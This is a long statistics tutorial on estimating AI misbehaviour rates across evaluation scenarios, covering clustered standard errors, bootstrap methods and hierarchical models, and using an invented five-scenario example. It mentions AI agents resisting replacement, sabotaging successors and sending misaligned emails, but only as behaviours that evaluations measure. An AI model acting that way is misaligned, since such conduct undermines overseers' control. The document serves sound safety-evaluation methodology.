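Psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s, because many of their experiments present people with a small set of words, faces or stories. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, use two possible titles for a brain imaging paper to explain the problem. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but an analysis that ignores differences between words supports only the first. The paper also quotes the psycholinguist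 Edmund Coleman, who wrote in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour would have little scientific point if their conclusions applied only to the materials tested.

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named the error in his 1973 article *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Treating a factor as fixed means assuming that the tested items are the only ones of interest, while treating it as random means assuming that they are a sample from a larger set. Researchers routinely treated the people in an experiment as random and the words as fixed, then drew conclusions about language in general. Psycholinguists changed their methods, but the problem persisted in much of psychology, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) took it up again in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. Their examples include tests of implicit attitudes, in which a few photographs of Black and white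 people stand for whole racial groups.

Ignoring differences between stimuli causes a larger error when an experiment has more participants. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate differences between stimuli. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the standardized effect shrank by an average of 17% once the analysis allowed for those differences. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, it shrank by 67%. Extra participants reduce the uncertainty that the standard analysis measures, but not the uncertainty from having few stimuli. Extra rollouts have the same effect in a propensity evaluation. The problem disappears if every participant sees a different set of stimuli, which corresponds to running every scenario once.

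Yarkoni proposes a practical test in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). A factor is random if researchers could repeat the study with different values of it and still be asking the same question. If another team wrote five new scenarios about AI agents resisting replacement, for example, most readers would call the result a replication and would worry if the rate came out at 3%. By this test, the original evaluator was making a claim about a wider population of scenarios, however the report was worded.

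Yarkoni's main case study is an extreme version of few scenarios and many rollouts. In 2014, 31 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants repeated an experiment on "verbal overshadowing", the finding that people who describe a criminal's face in words become worse at recognizing it. Every laboratory showed the same video of a criminal. The replication team reported a robust effect in one of two conditions, but Yarkoni argues that the data support a conclusion only about that video.

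A single video provides no way to estimate how much the effect varies between videos, so Yarkoni assumed a variance and recalculated. Even with a variance of 0.05, smaller than the 0.075 between laboratories, the 95% interval for the effect included negative values. An evaluator with one scenario can make a similar calculation. If scenario B were the only one, its rate would be 40% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If rates in comparable scenarios typically differ from their average by only 10 points, the standard error for an estimate of that average rises to 10.6 points. With the spread found in the running example, it would be 38 points.

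### How scenarios enter the study, and how treatments are assigned

Many propensity evaluations also test whether something in a scenario, such as a threat of replacement, makes misbehaviour more likely. Suppose that scenarios A and B contain such a threat and C, D and E do not. The misbehaviour rates are 65% with the threat and 4% without it, each based on hundreds of rollouts. But A and B differ from the other three in many other ways, and the study compares only two scenarios with three. Analysing the rollouts as if each were a separate scenario is a mistake that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named "pseudoreplication" in 1984. An ecologist makes it by fertilizing one pond, leaving another alone, taking a hundred water samples from each and analysing them as if every sample came from a different pond.

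The remedy is to run every scenario both with and without the threat, so that anything else that makes a scenario tempting affects both conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues varied their twelve features this way. The threat's effect may still differ between scenarios, and a claim about situations in general has to account for that variation.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule that covers both problems. Researchers need to adjust when they sampled only some of the clusters, or when whole clusters received the same treatment. If they draw individuals at random from an entire population, they can estimate its average without adjusting, however much neighbours resemble each other, and adjusting could make the interval far too wide. The paper therefore rejects economists' common practice of adjusting whenever observations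 in a group are correlated, assuming this can at worst make their results cautious.

The standard error can depend heavily on whether the clusters are treated as a sample or as the whole population. Abadie and colleagues used US census records of 2.6 million people to estimate the relationship between attending college and earnings. The standard error was 0.0012 with no adjustment for clustering and 0.0269 with the conventional adjustment by state. The conventional method treats the states as a small sample from an infinite population of states, but the data covered all fifty, plus Washington DC and Puerto Rico. A method that took this into account gave 0.0035.

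An evaluator can face the same situation if the population is a short list. Suppose that a company gives an AI agent exactly K kinds of task, and the evaluator picks k of them at random and builds one scenario for each. The standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the between-scenario term by the share of the population that remains untested:

Var = (1 − k/K) × σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

| Kinds of task in the population (K) | Tested (k) | Standard error |
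|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 5 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 16.6 points |
| Unlimited | 5 | 17.0 points |

This table runs from the fixed-scenario claim at one end to the population claim at the other. Even one untested task adds considerable uncertainty when rates differ this much across tasks.

Abadie and colleagues also point out that data contain no information about whether the sampling was clustered. An evaluator can therefore use an intraclass correlation of 0.62 to judge how large the between-scenario term is, but not to decide whether the error bar should include it. That decision depends on where the scenarios came from and what the evaluator wants to claim.

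### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The formula behind the population claim assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, but in most propensity evaluations they are not. A few researchers think of situations, build the ones that seem promising and revise them until the model does something of interest, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. There is no list of possible scenarios to sample from, so it is unclear what population the 17-point standard error refers to. A critic could reasonably conclude that this figure is as artificial as the 1.4-point figure it replaces.

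One reply is that an evaluator can treat the clustered error bar as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Another team with the same brief would have written five different scenarios, and the spread among the existing five is the only evidence in the data about how much that would have changed the result. Leaving this spread out of the error bar means assuming that new scenarios would average exactly the same, which is hard to believe when the rates run from 0% to 90%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Yarkoni's argument applies to every feature that a study holds constant. In a propensity evaluation, those include the judge model, the software that simulates the tools and the habits of the people who wrote the scenarios.

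This reply is sound as a rule of thumb, but the formula does not always give a minimum. If the evaluator deliberately chose very different scenarios, such as one from each of five industries, the average is likely to be more stable than the formula implies. If all five scenarios are adaptations of one successful idea, they resemble each other more than scenarios in the population do, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

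The evaluator can also define the population by the process that generates it. Sehwag and colleagues' automated pipeline, for instance, could in principle keep producing scenarios, and the existing ones are a sample of that potential output. A claim about this population has a definite meaning, but it covers the output of one pipeline, not the situations that AI agents meet at work. People who write scenarios by hand can do something similar by recording the brief, the number of drafts and the rule for discarding them. A reader would then know that the rate refers to, say, office scenarios that were kept after a pilot test for misbehaviour.

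Finally, the evaluator can restrict the claim to the five scenarios and report the small standard error. This is honest if the rest of the text makes no wider claim. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation advises organizations in draft guidance to make qualified claims and not to generalize benchmark results beyond their intended scope. A restricted claim is also useful when a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model behaves better than the last one on a fixed set of tests. Coleman's complaint applies to most other uses, because few people outside the project care about five invented offices for their own sake. People who quote the number also tend to leave out the restriction.

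None of these replies deals with selection bias, which shifts the long-run average itself. A wider error bar does not correct that shift. Suppose the evaluator drafted 25 scenarios and dropped 20 that looked unpromising. If the model would never have misbehaved in those 20, the rate over all 25 drafts is 5.7%, not 28.4%. The clustered interval around 28.4% includes 5.7% only because there are so few scenarios. Adding more scenarios chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without removing the bias. If the evaluator kept 100 scenarios out of 500 drafts, with the same mix of rates, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 36%, which excludes the true rate of 5.7%.

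The simple average can mislead even if the evaluator discards nothing, because it gives every scenario equal weight, and tempting situations may be rare in practice. If situations like A, B, C, D and E made up 1%, 2%, 7%, 20% and 70% of an agent's work, the model would misbehave in 2.8% of cases, a tenth of the reported rate. To correct for this, evaluators need to know how often each kind of situation occurs. They can find out by drawing scenarios from records of real use, but not from the rollouts.

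Researchers can choose scenarios that are likely to produce a behavior and still validly show that the behavior occurs. To find out whether a model ever sabotages its replacement, for example, it makes sense to test the scenarios where sabotage is most likely. But the rate of sabotage in those scenarios is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a wider population of scenarios.

### When one scenario deserves many rollouts

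Repeating a single scenario is the right design for some purposes. A company that sends a model the same instructions millions of times, with only small changes in the content, needs to know how often that one prompt fails. Suppose scenario B describes such a product. Its rate of 40% has a 95% interval of 33% to 47%, so 10,000 uses should produce about 3,300 to 4,700 cases of misbehaviour. The other four scenarios don't affect this forecast. Running B 2,000 times instead of 200 would narrow the margin of error from 6.8 percentage points to 2.1.

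Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for running each prompt many times. The method borrows from reliability engineering, in which manufacturers run components under stress until rare faults appear. Safety benchmarks usually try each prompt one to three times. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three trials, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

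Broadwater tested four older models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk. The main test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts than when the same prompts were run three times each. Multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of requests gives a forecast of incidents. The forecasts for Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were 5,361 and 1,262 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. Under a broader definition, which also counted gibberish and failures to refuse, they were 19,504 and 7,821.

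The calculation treats repeated answers to one prompt as independent trials. Broadwater calls this an approximation because conditions on the provider's servers could affect many answers at once. He warns that error bars based on it may be too narrow. The assumption is reasonable for a single prompt, but the forecast per 100,000 requests also depends on the requests resembling the 90 test prompts and arriving in equal proportions. Those prompts come from a safety benchmark, and ordinary users ask for dangerous things far less often.

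When the study averages over prompts, the choice of prompts again becomes a source of error. To compare temperatures, Broadwater computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping over prompts, which means recalculating the average on many random redraws of the 90 prompts. Each redraw keeps all of a prompt's answers together, so a hundred answers to one prompt are never counted as a hundred prompts.

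## Clustered standard errors when there are few scenarios

The standard error of 17 percentage points for the five scenarios came from estimating ρ and multiplying the variance by the design effect. A clustered standard error, which allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated, gives the same answer without an estimate of ρ. Economists use it routinely, and Miller recommends it for language model evaluations. It works well with hundreds of clusters, but with only five, the usual confidence interval computed from it is too narrow.

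### Miller's formula

Miller wrote the formula for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. For rollouts grouped by scenario, it is:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score of rollout i in scenario c, and s̄ is the overall misbehaviour rate. The first term, SE², is the square of the ordinary standard error, which treats all rollouts as independent. For every pair of different rollouts within each scenario, the triple sum multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall rate and adds up the products.

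In the running example, s̄ is 0.284. Two rollouts that both misbehave add 0.716 × 0.716, or 0.51, to the sum. Two that both behave well add 0.08, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.20. If all rollouts were independent, these contributions would roughly cancel. But in scenario A, both rollouts misbehave in 81% of pairs, so the sum is large. Over all five scenarios, the second term is 0.0229 and the first is 0.0002, so the clustered standard error is √0.0231, or 0.152.

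The formula omits pairs from different scenarios because it assumes that scenarios are independent. It doesn't need a model of how rollouts within a scenario are correlated, which *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* describes as an advantage of this family of methods.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages.

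| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of each ratio is the design effect. If the clusters were all the same size, these ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. In the running example, the ratio is almost 11, mainly because each cluster has 200 rollouts.

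### Averaging each scenario first

The triple sum has a simpler form when every scenario has the same number of rollouts. If the sum also includes each rollout paired with itself, which accounts for the SE² term, the total for one scenario is the square of its summed distances from s̄. That sum is m(p̂_c − s̄), where p̂_c is the scenario's observed rate. The formula becomes:

SE_clustered² = Σ_c [m(p̂_c − s̄)]² / (km)² = Σ_c (p̂_c − s̄)² / k²

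The number of rollouts, m, cancels out, leaving the standard deviation of the scenario rates divided by √k, which is 0.340/√5, or 0.152.

An evaluator can therefore treat the five scenario rates, rather than the thousand rollouts, as the data. The standard error still accounts for the noise within scenarios, because that noise adds to the spread of the observed rates. With only ten rollouts per scenario, chance would spread the observed rates more widely and the standard error would grow. Miller likewise recommends averaging a model's repeated answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

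Most software divides by k − 1 instead of k when it calculates a standard deviation. This multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1) and raises the standard error to 0.380/√5, or 0.170, which is the same figure we got from the design effect.

With unequal numbers of rollouts, the two approaches estimate different quantities. Suppose the evaluator runs scenario A 600 times and the other four 100 times each, and each scenario's rate stays the same. The rate over all rollouts is then 59.2%, while the average of the five scenario rates is still 28.4%. The average of the scenario rates is usually the better choice, because the rate over all rollouts depends on how the evaluator divided the computing time.

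### What goes wrong with five scenarios

Without the k/(k − 1) correction, the estimated variance is too low on average, by 20% with five scenarios, 5% with 20 and 2% with 50. Miller's formula omits the correction, but the bias is negligible in his examples. MacKinnon and Webb explain in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* that Stata, a statistics program popular with economists, includes it.

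The corrected variance is right on average, but an estimate from five numbers is very noisy. If scenario rates followed a bell curve, the standard error would be between about 35% and 167% of its correct value in 95% of studies. Under the same assumption, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would contain the true average in about 88% of studies instead of 95%, because the interval is too short when the standard error is too low. Without the correction, it would contain the true average in about 85%. For the five scenarios, the corrected interval is 28.4% plus or minus 33.3 points, or about −5% to 62%.

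The standard remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here k − 1, and is 2.78 for five scenarios, 2.26 for ten and 2.06 for 25. With 4 degrees of freedom, the interval for the example runs from about −19% to 76%. This is nearly useless as a measurement, but it fairly reflects how much we can learn from five such different scenarios about the average of a wider population.

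The t interval has exactly 95% coverage only if the scenario rates are normally distributed. Suppose that in 10% of scenarios a model misbehaves in 90% of rollouts, and that it never misbehaves in the others, so its average rate is 9%. In 59% of studies, the five scenarios would include none where the model misbehaves, so the evaluator would see no misbehaviour and calculate a standard error of zero. The t interval would therefore contain the true 9% in only about 41% of studies.

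### Limits below zero

The lower limit of −19% is impossible for a misbehaviour rate. It appears because the method builds a symmetric interval around an estimate near the low end of the possible range. The uncertainty is lopsided, since the true average can be at most 28 points below the estimate but up to 72 points above it.

Cutting the interval off at zero is legitimate because the true rate is never negative, so an interval of 0% to 76% contains it exactly as often. But this hides the negative lower limit, which shows that the approximation has failed, and it doesn't correct the upper limit, which may be too low.

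It is better to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps both limits between 0% and 100%. The rate of 28.4% becomes −0.92, and the standard error becomes 0.170/(0.284 × 0.716), or 0.84. Adding and subtracting 2.78 standard errors and converting back gives an interval of about 4% to 80%. The scenario rates have to be averaged before converting to log-odds, because scenario E's rate of 0% has no finite log-odds.

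Intervals designed for proportions, such as the Wilson interval, also stay between 0% and 100%, but the standard versions assume independent observations. For 284 cases in 1,000 rollouts, the Wilson interval is about 25.7% to 31.3%, almost the same as the original error bar. Intervals from Bayesian models of the scenario rates also stay between 0% and 100%.

### Bias-reduced variance

Many statistical packages offer a bias-reduced version of the clustered variance, called CR2. It enlarges each cluster's residuals, the differences between its scores and the fitted values, to compensate for the cluster's own influence on the fit. It normally comes with the Satterthwaite method, which lowers the degrees of freedom when clusters are unequal.

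For a simple average over scenarios of equal size, CR2 gives the same result as the t interval, −19% to 76%, because its correction is exactly k/(k − 1) and its degrees of freedom are k − 1. CR2 makes a difference when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. With 600 rollouts of scenario A and 100 of each other scenario, the degrees of freedom for the overall rate fall from 4 to about 2.1, and the t multiplier rises from 2.78 to just over 4.

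CR2 also helps in regressions that relate misbehaviour to a feature of the scenarios. The textbook chapter *Clustered and Robust Inference* simulated data with no true relationship and counted how often each method wrongly found one at the 5% significance level. With five clusters, a standard clustered t test did so in 11.0% of simulations and CR2 in 7.3%. Each figure is uncertain by two or three points because the chapter ran only 300 simulations per setting. CR2's correction is exact only under a simplified assumption about the errors, and clustered data violate that assumption.

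### Resampling whole scenarios

An evaluator can also bootstrap over scenarios, as Broadwater did over prompts. Each redraw takes five scenarios from the five tested, with replacement, so it might contain A twice and C not at all. The interval covers the middle 95% of the averages from these redraws.

For the running example, this range is about 3% to 62%. It contains no impossible values, but it is too narrow. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is 0.152, the same as the clustered standard error without the k/(k − 1) correction. Resampling also can't produce a kind of situation that the evaluator never tested or a scenario more extreme than A.

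The standard error depends on which units the evaluator redraws. Redrawing rollouts within the same five scenarios gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, which supports only a claim about those five scenarios. Published charts don't always make this clear. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and notes that the label leaves unclear what the bars represent.

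Arawjo also found that most AI developers who plot error bars show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time in large samples, and about 63% of the time with five scenarios and a t distribution, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly contains the true value. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would at least alert readers when there are few clusters.

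### Flipping signs

The wild cluster bootstrap is economists' usual remedy for few clusters. It tests a hypothesis about the average, such as "the average rate is 10%", in four steps:

1. Subtract the hypothesised rate from every score.
2. Toss a coin for each scenario. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all that scenario's results together.
3. Divide the new average by its clustered standard error to get a t statistic, and repeat from step 2 many times.
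4. The p-value is the share of t statistics at least as far from zero as the one from the real data.

If the hypothesis is true and the deviations are symmetric, each scenario's observed rate was as likely to fall below the hypothesised rate as above it.

Five scenarios allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Reversing all five signs turns a t statistic of 2 into −2, which has the same absolute value, so there are at most 16 different absolute values. The real data produce one of them. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, and no result can reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, proves that k clusters give only 2^(k−1) distinct absolute values.

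As a result, the test cannot reject the hypothesis that the average rate in the running example is 0%, which is plainly false because the model misbehaved 284 times. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, because scenario E's rate is zero and reversing its sign produces a second pattern that ties with the real data. A 95% confidence interval consists of every value that the test does not reject, so here it runs from 0% to 100%. A sixth scenario would lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/32, or 0.031.

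Webb multiplies each cluster's results by one of six numbers (±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2)) instead of only ±1. With five clusters, this gives 7,776 possible patterns. The p-values become much finer, but the data still come from five clusters, and the test rejects true hypotheses slightly too often.

Webb applied the methods to tax credits for graduates, using data from four Canadian provinces. For the effect on the share of university graduates, the clustered standard error gave a p-value below 0.001 with a normal distribution and 0.028 with a t distribution. The six-number version gave about 0.04. Flipping signs could only narrow the p-value to between 0 and 0.125.

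| Method, applied to the five scenarios | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, all rollouts independent | 26% to 31% |
| Clustered, normal distribution | −5% to 62% |
| Clustered, t distribution | −19% to 76% |
| Clustered, t distribution on the log-odds scale | 4% to 80% |
| Resampling whole scenarios | 3% to 62% |
| Flipping signs | 0% to 100% |

### Coverage in simulations and real benchmarks

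Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested Miller's formula on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and it justifies multiplying by 1.96. For each of 100 simulated models, they drew a true average success rate at random between 0 and 1, then gave every cluster of questions its own rate, scattered around that average by a random amount. This scatter implies a ρ of about 0.6 on average, close to the 0.62 of the running example. They generated 200 data sets from each true average, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true average.

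Clustered intervals from Miller's formula contained the true value less often than they should have, as did ordinary, bootstrap and Wilson intervals. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate had the right coverage at every sample size. Even with independent questions, where the central limit theorem should work best, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

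The comparison favours the Bayesian model because its assumptions match the process that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by changing how they drew the true averages, and the model still performed well. But they kept the same distribution of scatter between clusters, which is the assumption that matters most when there are few clusters. They also tested the clustered formula in its weakest form, without the k/(k − 1) correction or a t distribution. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data and did not test CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. The simulations are strong evidence against using Miller's formula unmodified on small samples, but they don't show that the corrected versions fail.

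Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured coverage on real test results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems in which many variants come from one template, much as many rollouts come from one scenario. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from a large pool and checked whether each interval contained the score for the whole pool.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
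|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval had about the same width in every row, while the true spread more than tripled. Resampling templates restored most of the lost coverage with 20 templates, but not with 10. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Resampling whole projects gave coverage of 91% with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one, because every redraw of a single project is identical and the interval has no width.

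Qiu's alternative is to take ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same test, and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores on both tests, even with a single project. For the five scenarios, a borrowed ρ of 0.3 would give a standard error of about 11 points and an interval of 7% to 50%. This is narrower than the t interval only because the evaluator relies on the borrowed ρ rather than the 0.62 suggested by the spread in the five scenarios. Qiu warns that ρ depends on both the model and the test, and found that estimates from fewer than about 15 groups of maths problems were much less reliable.

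### How many scenarios are enough

There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. *Clustered and Robust Inference* lists warnings in the literature about having fewer than 20, 30 or 50, citing the standard guide by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. MacKinnon (2025) says in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that researchers can't know when the number is large enough, because other features of the data can matter greatly.

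Webb simulated data with 30 observations per cluster and a ρ of 0.5, and tested a true hypothesis 50,000 times at the 5% level. A reliable method would reject it in 5% of cases, but tests that ignored the clusters rejected it in nearly half.

| Clusters | Clustered, normal distribution | Clustered, t distribution | Wild bootstrap with six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
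| 20 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 8.1% | 7.0% | 4.9% |

These figures are for tests of the relationship between two variables, which is harder to test than an average. If the clusters are equal in size and their rates follow a bell curve, the t interval for the average is exact even with five clusters. But misbehaviour rates are usually far from a bell curve, so evaluators can't count on better results than those in the table. The evidence supports using the t distribution at any number of scenarios and being sceptical of borderline results when there are fewer than about 30. With five or six scenarios, no correction gives an interval that is both narrow and trustworthy.

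Even with many scenarios, clustered standard errors can be unreliable if only a few scenarios have the feature under study. MacKinnon and Webb show that if only one of many clusters receives a treatment, the clustered standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more, and tests at the 5% level can reject a true null hypothesis over 80% of the time. This happens because the analysis fits the treated cluster's average perfectly, leaving no residual to estimate how much such clusters vary.

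Suppose only scenario A contains a threat of replacement. Its rate is 90%, and the other four average 13%. The clustered standard error of this 77-point difference is only 9 points, which reflects only the variation among the other four scenarios. If scenarios with a threat vary as much as those four do, the correct standard error is about 21 points, and scenarios with a threat may well vary more. The wild cluster bootstrap also fails in this situation.

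### Two models on the same scenarios

When two models face the same scenarios, the evaluator should apply the clustered formula to the difference between their rates in each scenario, so that temptation common to both models cancels out. In the earlier comparison, the differences were −5, 20, 0, 0 and 0 points, which average 3 points with a standard error of 4.4. Treating the two models' rates as independent would have given a standard error of about 25 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the differences across scenarios, here mostly the 20-point gap in scenario B, and the evaluator still has only five differences from which to estimate that variation. The t interval runs from about −9 to 15 points, and a sign-flip test still can't produce a p-value below 0.0625.

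## Hierarchical models and partial pooling

A hierarchical model describes how misbehaviour rates vary from one scenario to the next, whereas clustered standard errors measure only how far the average rate might be off. The model treats each scenario's rate as a draw from a distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. The evaluator can then predict the rate for a new scenario.

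### Complete, no and partial pooling

Suppose the evaluator wants a rate for scenario D, which produced 4 cases in 200 rollouts. Complete pooling assumes all scenarios have the same rate, so the estimate for D is 28.4%, which is plainly wrong. With no pooling, the evaluator estimates five unrelated rates and gets 2% for D, but D's results then carry no information about any other scenario, tested or untested. Partial pooling assumes the rates differ but come from a common distribution. The estimate for D then combines D's data with the other scenarios' data, weighted by how informative each is.

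A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes complete pooling as the case where the variance between groups is zero, and no pooling as the case where it is infinite. It uses the batting records of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. Roberto Clemente had hit 40% and Max Alvis 16%, while the overall average was 27%. Partial pooling moved Clemente's estimate down to 32% and Alvis's up to 22%. Over the rest of the season they hit 35% and 20%, so for both players the partially pooled estimate was closer than the early average.

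### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model has two lines, in which "~" means "is drawn from" and y_i is the number of misbehaving rollouts in scenario i:

p_i ~ Beta(α, β)

y_i ~ Binomial(m, p_i)

The beta distribution covers rates between 0 and 1, and its parameters α and β set its shape. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average misbehaviour rate μ over all scenarios. The larger the sum α + β, the more tightly the scenarios' rates cluster around that mean. When α and β are both below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most scenarios near 0% or 100%.

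The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). The intraclass correlation for yes/no data is the variance of the rates divided by μ(1 − μ), so

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The simplest way to fit the model is to choose α and β to match the evaluator's existing estimates of ρ and the mean. For the five scenarios, ρ = 0.62 gives α + β = 0.61, and a mean of 28.4% then gives α ≈ 0.17 and β ≈ 0.44.

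Maximum likelihood instead finds the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging over the unknown p_i gives the probability of each count:

P(y_i) = C(m, y_i) × B(α + y_i, β + m − y_i) / B(α, β)

Here C(m, y_i) is the number of ways to choose y_i rollouts from m, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. The software multiplies these probabilities across scenarios and finds the α and β that maximize their product. For the five scenarios, the estimates are α ≈ 0.27 and β ≈ 0.70, which give an average rate of 28% and a ρ of 0.51. This ρ is lower than 0.62 because maximum likelihood tends to understate the spread when there are few scenarios.

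A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. A range that contains 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Software usually approximates the posterior by drawing thousands of parameter values from it, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

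### The logistic model

The logistic model places the scenarios on the log-odds scale:

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = γ + u_i

u_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

y_i ~ Binomial(m, p_i)

The parameter γ is the average log-odds, u_i is how much more or less tempting scenario i is than average, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether AI models' advice neglects the user's goal, fitted a model of this kind and found a σ of 1.31. A scenario one standard deviation above average therefore had e^1.31 ≈ 3.7 times the odds of an average one. For the five invented scenarios, maximum likelihood gives γ ≈ −2.2 and a much larger σ of about 3.2.

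This model is easier to extend than the beta-binomial. An evaluator can add a term for whether a scenario includes a threat of replacement, or a second random effect for scenarios that share an environment. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied misaligned emails between AI agents in simulated markets. Emails from the same sender resemble each other, as do emails from the same market run, so the analysis has one random effect for the run and another for the sender within it.

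Fitting is harder because averaging over u_i leaves no exact formula for the probability of a count. The software has to approximate that average or use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can also fail. In Stan's tutorial, the first fit to the baseball data produced 87 warnings of numerical trouble, and the model had to be rewritten in an equivalent form.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a separate problem because their log-odds are infinite. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had this problem with two Claude models, which chose the target product in nearly 100% of trials under some conditions. Its analysis kept the estimates finite by using a prior that makes extreme effects unlikely. In the hierarchical model, the normal distribution of u_i likewise keeps the estimate for scenario E finite.

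Converting γ back to a percentage gives the misbehaviour rate in a typical scenario, not the average rate over all scenarios. In the fitted model, the typical rate is about 10%, while the average is about 27% because a minority of very tempting scenarios raises it. The two rates differ because a large change in log-odds changes the rate very little near 0% or 100%. For example, scenarios A and D have rates of 90% and 2%, which average 46%. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −3.89, which average −0.85, and that converts to 30%. To get the average rate, the evaluator has to convert each possible scenario's log-odds to a rate before averaging.

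### How far pooling moves an estimate

Suppose the evaluator estimates scenario i's rate as a weighted average of its observed rate p̂_i and the overall mean μ:

estimate = w × p̂_i + (1 − w) × μ

The observed rate differs from the true p_i by sampling noise, with variance σ_w²/m. The overall mean differs from p_i because scenarios differ, with variance σ_b². The two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

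w²σ_w²/m + (1 − w)²σ_b²

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)

With 200 rollouts per scenario, w is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.00044), or about 0.997. Partial pooling moves the estimate for scenario A from 90% to 89.8% and the estimate for scenario E from 0% to 0.1%. With five rollouts per scenario, w is about 0.89, so a scenario where the model misbehaved in all five would get an estimate of 92%. With a single rollout, w equals ρ.

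In the beta-binomial model, the same weight is m/(m + α + β), which is equivalent to adding α + β rollouts at the average rate to each scenario's data. For the five scenarios, α + β is 0.61. For the baseball players it was about 64, more than the 45 real attempts, so their estimates moved a long way toward the average.

*Aspirin*, a worked example that combines six studies of aspirin after heart attacks, describes partial pooling as a trade-off in which each study's estimate becomes slightly biased towards the common mean but more precise. A propensity evaluation with hundreds of rollouts per scenario gains little from pooling. It helps much more when there are many scenarios with only a few rollouts each.

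### Predicting an unseen scenario

For an evaluation like the running example, the main benefit of a hierarchical model is that it also describes scenarios outside the test. The fitted distribution of rates is a prediction for a sixth scenario, if that scenario comes from the same population as the first five. The table gives the probability that the new scenario's rate falls in each range, under three fits to the same five results.

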